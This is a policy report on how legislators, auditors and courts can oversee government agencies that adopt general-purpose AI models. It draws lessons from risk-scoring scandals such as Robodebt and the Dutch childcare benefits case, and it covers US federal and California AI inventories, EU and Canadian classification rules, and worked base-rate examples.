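# Overseeing government agencies that adopt general-purpose AI models: lessons from risk-scoring controversies

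## Risk scores, general-purpose models and the controversies in brief

Government agencies decide who receives benefits, whose tax returns to inspect and which reports of child neglect lead to a home visit. For more than a decade, many agencies have used risk-scoring tools to help make these decisions. These tools are statistical models that give a person, family or application a number meant to predict a bad outcome, such as fraud or harm to a child. Auditors, courts and journalists have closely examined some of these tools, and agencies have withdrawn several, in some cases after their use had seriously harmed people.

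The same agencies are now adopting general-purpose models, which are AI models that do many different tasks from written instructions without being built for any one of them. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Specialists call the most capable models available at a given time frontier models. Legislators, auditors and judges who learned oversight by working on risk scores now have to oversee these models too, and only part of what they learned applies.

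### How a risk score works

Suppose a welfare office wants to find benefit applications that contain a serious error. It cannot check them all, so it hires a developer to build a tool that picks out the likely ones.

The developer starts with past cases, usually several years of closed files. Each file holds the facts the office had when the application came in (household size, declared income, previous claims) and a record of what happened afterwards. The developer chooses one outcome from these records, called the target variable, for the model to predict. Here it might be whether a caseworker later recorded an overpayment. Caseworkers are the officials who handle individual cases and, once the tool is running, see its output.

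A recorded overpayment can result from an honest mistake or the office's own error rather than fraud, and fraud that nobody investigated appears in the data as a clean file. If the office used to investigate some neighbourhoods more than others, the data will contain more overpayments from those neighbourhoods, even if their true rate was no higher. The target variable is often a proxy for the outcome the agency cares about, and a model can predict the proxy very well but the outcome itself poorly.

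Next the developer fits the model, using a program that searches for the combination of facts that best separates the files with the recorded outcome from the files without it. In one of the simplest methods, logistic regression, the program gives every fact a weight, adds the weighted facts into a total *t*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−t). Other methods combine hundreds of small decision trees. Their arithmetic is much harder for a person to follow, but they also produce a number for each new application. A careful developer keeps back some of the old files during fitting and checks the scores against the outcomes recorded in them.

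The score has no effect until the agency sets a threshold and attaches an action to it. For example, everyone above 0.7 might have to send in more documents, get a visit from an investigator, or wait for their money. The agency cannot settle either choice with statistics. If two offices use the same model and threshold, but one responds to a high score with a phone call and the other stops payment, the second has a far more dangerous system.

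### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 applications, of which 3% are wrong. Its tool flags 80% of the wrong applications and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong applications | Sound applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 970 sound applications in the top row are false positives: people or cases that a tool, or a caseworker, has wrongly flagged. They outnumber the 240 correct flags four to one, so only about one flag in five is right. Most people expect better from a tool that "catches 80%". The trouble is that sound applications are so common that even a small error rate among them yields a large pile of mistakes. If *p* is the share of applications that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the tool catches and *f* the share of sound applications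 that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here is 0.024 / 0.121, or just under 20%. The same tool in an office where 10% of applications are wrong would be right in 47% of its flags. Where only 1% are wrong, it would be right in 7%. So a supplier's figures from one agency may mean little in another, even if nobody has touched the model.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more real errors. If a stricter setting caught half of the wrong applications and flagged 2% of the sound ones, the office would have 150 correct flags and 194 false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to a flagged person and on the consequences of missing an error.

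Overall accuracy is the most misleading figure. The tool in the table classifies 8,970 of 10,000 applications correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise about 90% accuracy, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate.

To decide whether to buy the tool, the office also needs to compare it with a baseline, the existing and usually human process that it would replace. Checking 1,210 applications at random would find about 36 wrong ones. The tool finds 240, nearly seven times as many, but the office was probably not choosing at random before. If its experienced caseworkers used to find 200 wrong applications when they picked the same number by hand, the tool finds 40 more, but if they used to find 260, it finds 20 fewer.

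### The main controversies

Several of the best-known scandals involved no prediction. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials wrote a fixed rule and a computer applied it to everyone. The scheme had no target variable and did not learn from past cases.

| Country | Tool | What it decided or influenced | Kind | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Robodebt | Which welfare recipients owed money back | Fixed rule | Government conceded a court case in 2019, then refunded the debts |
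| US (Michigan) | MiDAS | Which unemployment claimants had committed fraud | Fixed rules | State ended the fully automatic findings in 2015 and later settled a class action |
| US (Arkansas) | Home-care allocation formula | Hours of care for disabled people | Fixed rules | State judge struck it down in 2018 |
| UK | Ofqual grading model | Grades for students whose exams the pandemic cancelled | Fixed formula | Government dropped it within days in 2020 |
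| Spain | BOSCO | Who qualified for cheaper electricity | Fixed rules | Supreme Court ordered access to the source code in 2025 |
| Netherlands | Childcare benefit risk model | Which claims officials checked | Predictive model, alongside harsh fixed rules on repayment | Cabinet resigned in 2021; state began compensation |
| Netherlands | SyRI | Whom authorities investigated for welfare fraud | Risk model; the state kept its workings secret | Court ruled it unlawful in 2020 |
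| Netherlands (Rotterdam) | Welfare fraud model | Which recipients the city re-examined | Predictive model | City stopped using it in 2021 |
| Netherlands (Amsterdam) | Smart Check | Which welfare applications got extra scrutiny | Predictive model | City abandoned it after a pilot in 2023 |
| UK | DWP Advances model | Which requests for benefit advances staff reviewed | Predictive model | Department kept it after finding disparities |
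| France | CNAF score | Which benefit recipients inspectors audited | Predictive model | Rights groups took it to the top administrative court in 2024 |
| US (Allegheny County) | Family Screening Tool | Which reports about children led to an investigation | Predictive model | County kept it despite outside criticism |
| US (Wisconsin and elsewhere) | COMPAS | Bail, sentencing and parole | Predictive model | Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed it in 2016, with warnings |

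Five of these thirteen systems ran on fixed rules or formulas, so an overseer who asked agencies only about machine learning would have missed them. Predictive models and fixed rules also fail in different ways. A predictive model's errors may fall unevenly across groups, and someone has to measure how they are distributed. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reported that fairness analyses by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found significant disparities in its Advances model by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. If a fixed rule is itself mistaken, a lawyer can find the mistake by reading the rule, and adjusting a threshold will not correct it.

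### How a general-purpose model differs

A supplier trains a general-purpose model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions. An agency sends the model an instruction, often with documents attached, and the model generates a reply piece by piece.

DSIT, Britain's technology department, has published an unusually full account of one such system. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, describes a chatbot for the government's website that the department was then testing with at most 2,000 users. When someone types a question, ordinary software first rejects it if it contains something like a phone number or a bank card number. A Claude model then sorts the question into a category. A search engine looks for relevant passages in about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into some 700,000 pieces, and the model writes an answer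 from those passages. A language model screens the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees the answer, which includes links to the source pages.

The same kind of model sorts, writes and checks here, and with a different instruction it could draft a letter refusing somebody a pension. A legislator can sensibly ask whether a county should have a child-welfare score, but because a general-purpose model has no single purpose, asking whether the county should have Claude is not very useful until somebody specifies the use. Some US agencies have already had this problem when listing their systems. In interviews for Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), federal employees described agencies that entered the same tool several times for different offices and gave it different risk classifications.

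*The agency did not train the model.* According to DSIT, the GOV.UK team does no training and has produced no training data. An auditor therefore has no past cases to examine and no target variable chosen by the agency to question. The auditor can use the team's test questions and ideal answers to assess how the system performs, but not why. The contrast with risk scores is only partial, since a private company built COMPAS and the judges who saw its scores had not trained it either. But a local agency could in principle build a risk score from its own files, as some did, while hardly any agency could build a frontier model.

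The agency does control the instructions that its staff write. The GOV.UK team's instructions ask the model to ignore its earlier training and use only GOV.UK content, but the model may not follow them perfectly, which is one reason for the links and the second check. Staff can also change a sentence in the instructions in a minute, whereas changing the weights in a scoring tool takes a developer and normally leaves a new version behind. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, objects in its paper on asylum policy, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), that nothing guarantees that officials will not alter the instructions case by case. The group offers no evidence that officials have done this, but an agency that keeps no dated copy of its instructions could not show that they haven't.

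General-purpose models also differ from risk scores in that their output is *text instead of a number*. Britain's Home Office uses a language model to summarise interviews with asylum seekers, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. A second tool searches and summarises information about conditions in their home countries. A legal opinion reported in 2026 by EIN, an immigration law information service, stressed that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index the sources. A risk flag can be wrongly present or wrongly absent, but a summary can be right in everything it says and still omit the one sentence that decides a claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which specialists read every summary before any decision-maker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.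 Summaries have no threshold that the agency could adjust to lower that rate. Someone who reads only the summary can't see what is missing from it, and these summaries did not say where in the transcript each point came from.

*Answers vary between runs.* A scoring formula gives the same number for the same file every time. A general-purpose model usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance from among the likely ones, so two runs on one file may produce different summaries, only one of which mentions the torture. Changing the settings can reduce this variation but doesn't reliably remove it. Overseers therefore need to test a case more than once, and the agency has to keep what the model wrote, since running it again may not reproduce it. DSIT keeps questions and answers for twelve months.

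Finally, *the supplier can change the model*. According to the GOV.UK record, which names the exact version in use, the team constantly monitors for updates or changes that may affect performance. Naming a version gives some protection until the supplier retires it. Scoring tools also become less accurate over time, as the population comes to differ from the records they were built on. But a general-purpose model can change even when the agency, its instructions and its applicants stay the same.

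General-purpose models can also be used for risk scoring. An official can paste an application into a chatbot and ask how suspicious it looks on a scale of one to ten. The result is in effect a risk score, but one produced without past cases, a chosen target variable or a measured error rate. The arithmetic of the 10,000 applications still applies in full, because it depends only on how often the flags are right.

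### What agencies use the models for in 2026

Agencies use general-purpose models mostly for less dramatic work. Drafting reports, emails and routine letters is probably the most familiar use. New York State gives employees an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. Government Technology reported that 41% of the participants in the state's pilot training for the assistant had never used generative AI (AI that produces text or images) before.

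*Summarising case files* comes closer to decisions about people. The Home Office found that decision-makers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster per case than a comparison group without them, a saving of 32%. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes. Sampled decisions were of similar quality with and without the tools. This evidence is better than most agencies have because it includes a baseline. But participants logged their own cases, the groups were small, and the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the finding on quality applies to vetted summaries. Ministers describe the tool as an aid. According to the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in April, decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim.

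GOV.UK Chat is one of several government tools for *answering the public*. Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen the company to help build and pilot a GOV.UK assistant that will begin with employment support. The DWP offers jobseekers an AI work assistant, which runs on Claude models, according to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a voice bot for its call centres. GovExec (2026) found it among the 215 uses the department had labelled high-impact, the federal term for uses with serious consequences for people.

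*Sorting documents* is an older job that narrower models can also do. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes tools that scan about 25,000 documents a day, label the department's incoming post and list customers who may be vulnerable. The choice of categories matters a good deal. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that two tools at the US Administration for Children and Families pick out grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

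An *agent* is a general-purpose model that a developer has connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps, such as opening a case file, looking up an address in another database, filling in a form and sending a letter. A caseworker who reads a model's summary at least has a chance to notice a mistake before anything happens, but an agent may already have sent a letter containing the mistake unless the agency has built in a stop.

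The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collected 200 examples of government AI use for *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* and found mainly long-standing rule-based systems, some machine learning and only limited generative AI. It warned that the sample was not representative, and its comparison data, which stop in March 2025, are old for this field. The US federal government counts its AI uses more systematically. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that generative AI uses at eleven agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, or from about 6% to a quarter of all their AI uses.

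Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses of all kinds at 41 federal agencies for 2025, 69% more than the year before. Nearly 60% of those with a known status were still pilots or had not yet started. Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research projects and had not changed what it did very much. The count leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A chatbot for tens of thousands of people also counts as one use, the same as a single laboratory's image classifier. A White House budget official gave a more informative figure, that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

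Surveys of staff measure actual use more directly. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reported from Gallup polling that in late 2025, 21% of American public-sector employees used AI at work several times a week or more, and 43% used it at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023. The 43% figure is probably higher by now, because use among all American workers had reached 52% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). A Hoover Institution survey of more than a thousand civil servants in twelve states found that one in four used AI, but it asked only about generative AI.

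The newest figures come from Japan, whose Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the government's own generative AI service. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) reported that 71.7% of those who used it at least weekly were satisfied, and that the agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week per person. The time saving is based on officials' own impressions, and nobody was checking whether their work got better.

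Some civil servants also use AI tools that their departments did not provide. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,265 British civil servants in which 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used such tools. That is roughly one in six respondents using models that their employer did not choose and may not know about.

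## Finding every use and deciding which ones are high-stakes

Oversight starts with listing every system an agency uses, because an overseer cannot judge a system it doesn't know about. Someone then has to sort the list by how much is at stake in each use, because an agency doesn't have enough staff to test its meeting scheduler as thoroughly as its fraud model. Governments have done both tasks badly, even though they sound clerical.

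### California's empty list

A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems. For the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), officials wrote to 204 agencies. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

The next edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. The prison service has three of the six in use. It uses one, COMPAS, to plan rehabilitation. Another scores prisoners' risk from 1 to 5, and those who score 5 are barred from the state's community reentry programmes. The unemployment office uses one to sort claims by fraud risk. The state university has one that flags suspected cheating in exams and another that estimates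 whether AI wrote a student's essay.

According to Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, some of these systems were already running when the state reported having none. The department's explanation, reported in the HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*, is that officials reviewed the agencies' answers in more detail and asked more questions. That may be part of the reason, but the department also says it interviewed agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. Such interviews can remove entries from a list (six agencies withdrew seven systems), but they are a poor way to find missing ones. An agency that declared nothing could still expect not to be questioned. An opinion article in CalMatters (2026) concluded that laws of this kind fail even to tell the public what the government is doing.

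The law covers only systems that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". Officials asked agencies whether a system's output was simple and led directly to a decision, or was more complex and contributed to a wider review. All seven withdrawn systems came off the list partly because they had no simplified output. That seems right for a traffic research tool or a cybersecurity monitor, since neither is used to make decisions about people. But the same question would also keep off the list a tool that writes three pages about a named applicant.

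The list does include two uses of general-purpose models. California's cannabis regulator is developing a tool that sends photographs of packaging to an OpenAI model, with instructions that cite the regulations, and the model returns an assessment of whether the packaging might appeal to children. A university campus built a custom GPT to check whether job applicants met the minimum qualifications, and dropped it in October 2025. Both tools produce something close to a verdict, so they fit a law written for tools that produce scores.

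US federal agencies have had similar trouble. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies, and two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI. The Small Business Administration has used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to combat fraud in pandemic loans. But it did not comply with the inventory law until spring 2026, according to a GAO finding reported by FedScoop.

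### The federal rule, step by step

Federal agencies now sort their AI under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

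An agency first decides whether a system is AI. The definition includes even very simple statistical models but excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. This step would have excluded Robodebt before anyone asked how much harm it could do.

The next test determines how most uses are classified. A use is high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's rights, health or access to government services. Human oversight does not exempt a use. But under a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the result. In practice these two points are in tension, because the easiest way to argue that the AI was not a principal basis is to point to the human who decided.

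Vought then lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, patient diagnosis, decisions on asylum and immigration status, hiring and firing of federal staff, and decisions on benefits, including fraud detection. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. But the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency that has already concluded that its AI does not serve as one can argue that the presumption never applied.

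For every high-impact use, the agency must carry out seven practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for real-world results; if it cannot see the code, model or data, query the service and study what comes back |
| Impact assessment | Write down the purpose, data, costs, possible harms and expected benefit compared with the existing process; get comments from an uninvolved reviewer inside the agency; have an official sign for the risk |
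| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the system or the way staff use it |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they send |

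The testing practice suits general-purpose models well, since an agency that buys access to Claude or GPT normally doesn't see the model's weights. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all seven practices or stop using the AI, but Brookings found gaps in most entries for deployed high-impact systems.

An agency can lawfully avoid the practices either by waiving them or by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify it every year. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* covered about 20 agencies' compliance plans from 2025, and none of those agencies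 said it had approved a waiver. The agencies may be showing restraint, or they may hardly need waivers because they can decide that a use is not high-impact.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in or out, and the agency must still apply the seven practices "where practicable". Vought sets no maximum number of people or months. A pilot can affect real claims, and its small size does not reduce the harm to a claimant who loses money.

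### What the federal sorting produced

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. They labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact and put another 110 in a category for uses they had first presumed high-impact but then decided were not. These counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from the file that OMB publishes.

The sources disagree on other counts. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same figures of 3,611 and 445, but it reports 56 reporting agencies and 105% growth, compared with 41 agencies and 69% growth in Brookings. The growth rates differ because Government Executive counted 1,757 uses for 2024, while the Brookings percentage implies about 2,100.

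The difference between departments is more troubling. According to AI Analytics, Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, and Health and Human Services labelled 2 of 447. Brookings classed 89 of the health department's uses as health and medical. The two departments do different work, but it seems unlikely that they interpret the definition of high-impact in the same way.

Brookings also matched more than a thousand uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Under the Biden administration's rule, agencies had asked whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Of the uses that agencies had flagged under that rule, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label. For more than half of the uses that lost it, agencies said the AI was not the principal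 basis for a decision.

Most uses kept their labels after the rule changed, and the new test explains most of the labels that were lost. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover trivial uses, such as spell-checking a refusal letter.

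A tool at the housing department, HUD, is a borderline case. HUD sends about $77 billion a year to grantees, and its acting finance chief wants to use AI to collect information on every cheque they write to a vendor, along with the supporting invoice or contract. In *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*, Bracken (2026) reported a pilot with ten grantees and a launch planned for 30 September, but found no matching entry in HUD's inventories. A source at the department said HUD was updating the list. Agencies must list pilots and tools in development, but only once a year. HUD seems to have begun preparing the launch in January, just after the 2025 list was due.

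The same software could be high-impact in one use and not in another. The tool is high-impact if it marks a payment as suspicious and HUD freezes a shelter's grant largely because of that mark, but not if it only files invoices.

### One summary under five rules

Cases like HUD's become common with general-purpose models, because a caseworker can use the same licence to write thank-you letters and to screen people for eligibility, and purchase records don't show which uses took place.

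Suppose a caseworker is deciding a disability benefit claim with a 60-page file. A model writes a one-page summary that gives no score or recommendation but leaves out a doctor's letter. The caseworker reads the summary, glances at the file and refuses the claim.

Under *M-25-21*, benefit decisions are among the uses presumed to be high-impact, so the classification depends on whether the summary was a principal basis for the decision. The agency would probably reply that the basis was the evidence in the file. But it bought the tool to save reading time, and caseworkers save time largely by reading less of the file. Once they stop reading it, the summary is their only evidence. Vought wrote "a principal basis", and a decision can have more than one, so the better reading is that this summary qualifies, although the agency itself decides whether it does.

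California's definition does not cover the summary, because a page of prose is not a score, classification or recommendation. If the model added the line "criteria probably not met", the law would cover the tool. The supplier could then take the tool back out of the law's scope by deleting that line, without changing the slant of the rest of the page.

The *EU's AI Act* lists high-risk uses by purpose, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The supplier of a tool that summarizes benefit claims would surely invoke this exemption, and would have to document why it applies. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health or finances,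 cannot be exempt. Lawyers could dispute whether a summary of a disability claim evaluates the claimant's health or only repeats what the file says about it.

Under the Act, an agency that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider, even though it did not build the model. These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

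Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as systems that replace it, so the summary falls under it. The department answers a questionnaire to score the system. A system that scores up to 25% of the available points is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Strong safeguards reduce the score by 15%. Level I is for brief, easily reversed effects and Level IV is for permanent ones, and the department's duties increase with the level. A disability claim might be rated Level II or III, depending largely on how hard a wrong refusal is to undo.

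Grading avoids an all-or-nothing dispute over whether a use counts as high-stakes. But the department still does its own scoring, and one of the main safeguards at Levels III and IV is that a human must make the final decision. That requirement adds nothing when the AI only writes a summary, because a human already makes the decision.

In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered how heavily the recipient of an output relies on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under data protection law if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left with a bank that could not explain the score and a credit agency that did not have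 to. The caseworker in the example certainly drew strongly on the summary, but the ruling concerned a probability, and a court would have to extend it to cover a written summary.

Only the Canadian rule clearly covers the summary. Under M-25-21, the AI Act and SCHUFA, much depends on how often caseworkers decide without opening the file. An agency can't learn this by inspecting the software, but it can from its computer logs, which it should check before it classifies the tool.

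### Sorting by task

A better approach is to classify the tasks people give models rather than the models themselves. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, did this for police forces in England and Wales. They identified 15 tasks that language models could do, from answering an officer's questions about policy to writing the report that prosecutors see before a charge. They then examined 17 risks, of which seven concern the model's output, three its input, two its evaluation, and five the engineering and supply of the tool. For each risk, they asked how it could make a case proceed when it should stop, or stop when it should proceed, and they gave 42 examples.

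The stakes can differ greatly between tasks. If a model searches a huge body of video for a "person on a bicycle" and misses some frames, the police may still be better off, because no officer could have watched it all in time. Errors in a witness statement can be more serious. In a trial by Hertfordshire police, a tool wrote that a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody in the interview had described her. Calder and colleagues point out that such an error can pass into the case summary, which a court may use for sentencing if the defendant pleads guilty. Whoever sorts the tasks therefore has to check how each output will be used later.

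Their list shows what can go wrong, without measuring how often it does, and it leaves out general office work. It is still a usable model for other agencies. A benefits office with one chatbot licence might start like this:

| Task | Mistake to worry about | Who would notice | High-stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a notice about opening hours | Wrong date | Most readers | No |
| Translating a claimant's letter | Changed meaning | Perhaps nobody in the office | Yes |
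| Summarising a claim file | Missing evidence | Someone who reads the whole file | Yes |
| Ranking claims for fraud checks | False positives | Someone who measures them | Yes |

Managers will object that nobody can list every task because staff think of new ones daily. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* calls it "impracticable" to report every use of commercial AI individually. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* gives estimated licence counts for broad categories of use, which is manageable but gives little information about whose affairs are affected.

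The objection rules out listing every instance, but an overseer needs only a list of the kinds of task. OMB's guidance already works this way. It names 20 common tasks, such as scheduling meetings and writing first drafts, that an agency can report together, and requires a separate entry for anything high-impact. Calder and colleagues needed only 15 entries to cover a good part of police work.

OMB's grouping can put very different uses under one task, however. One of the 20 tasks is summarising "a lengthy report", which could be a study of bridge corrosion or a social worker's report on a family. An agency can fix this by listing separately every task that takes in a named person's case file or adds something to it. Staff would then have to get a new task listed before trying it on a real case. That will slow down some useful experiments, and staff who already bring in their own AI tools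 may ignore the rule.

Senior officials do not always know which AI tools their staff use. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that a false detail in the intelligence behind a ban on visiting football fans had come from Microsoft's Copilot. Calder and colleagues recount that the force had believed its staff found that detail through Google. An overseer should therefore check an agency's list of AI uses against purchase records and network logs, and talk to the people who handle cases.

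### What carries over

Just as with risk scores, overseers need to ask every agency what it uses and press hardest on those that report nothing. They also need to include fixed-rule systems, whatever the local definition of AI.

An inventory of risk-scoring tools needed only one line per tool, because each tool had one job. For a general-purpose model, the inventory should have a separate line for each task, describing what the task is, what material it uses and whom it affects. The agency should revise the inventory whenever staff start using the model for a new task, since a yearly update comes too late.

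A general-purpose model can do harm through output that looks ordinary, such as a case summary that leaves out a doctor's letter. Overseers therefore can't recognise a dangerous system by its output as easily as they could when it produced a score or a flag. California's law still depends on spotting that kind of output.

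## Checking that the agency has the legal power and a real need

Once an overseer knows which of an agency's uses are high-stakes, it should check the legal basis and need for them before testing their accuracy. A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause enormous harm if the law never allowed the decision or the penalty was far too severe. In Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which are among the most notorious cases in this field, bad policy probably did more damage than bad prediction.

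### How Robodebt produced false debts

Unemployed people and students in Australia get benefits that depend on their income in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services checked the income they reported. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to prove they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so got a debt. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to look for payslips that were at least five years old.

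Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, a total of $26,000, and then stops work to study. Her student benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. (These benefit rates are invented to keep the sums simple.) While studying, she earns nothing and truthfully reports no income.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
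|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she should have received | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she did receive | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

In this example, the tax office has the correct figure for the woman's annual income and she has reported her fortnightly income correctly, so better data would not have helped her. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the money evenly over the year.

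Few benefit recipients who have any income have a stable one over the year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, reports in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that fewer than 3% of those on youth payments did, and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit. More than 90% of the people with variable incomes had periods when their income was over $100 a fortnight above or below their average. Deanna Amato, whose test case ended the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then studied, much like the woman in the example.

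The department treated the result of the division by 26 as proof of a debt. The same calculation would have done far less harm if the department had used it only as a reason to ask an employer for payslips.

### The legal advice

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, heard of the idea in October 2014. In November its lawyers advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In February 2015 officials told two ministers in writing that the scheme would need a change in the law. By 3 March officials had prepared a version for Cabinet in which they wrote that no change was needed. They did not mention averaging and falsely wrote that income would be assessed in the same way as before. Cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as part of a package that the government expected to save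 $1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, knew of the warning, did not ask why it had disappeared, and so allowed a misleading proposal to reach Cabinet. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quoted that finding at length. He also noted that the government continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt.

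The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017, while it was running, and concluded that it complied with the law. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior social services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The commission cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

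According to the Royal Commission's findings, department officials misled the Ombudsman by handing over the 2014 legal advice but claiming that it concerned a different proposal. They held back the instructions the department had given the lawyers, which would have shown that the claim was false. An overseer who asks for legal advice should therefore also ask for the instructions the lawyers received.

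### The settlements

The government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) put at $1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about $112 million was new money for the class. At the time, the judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

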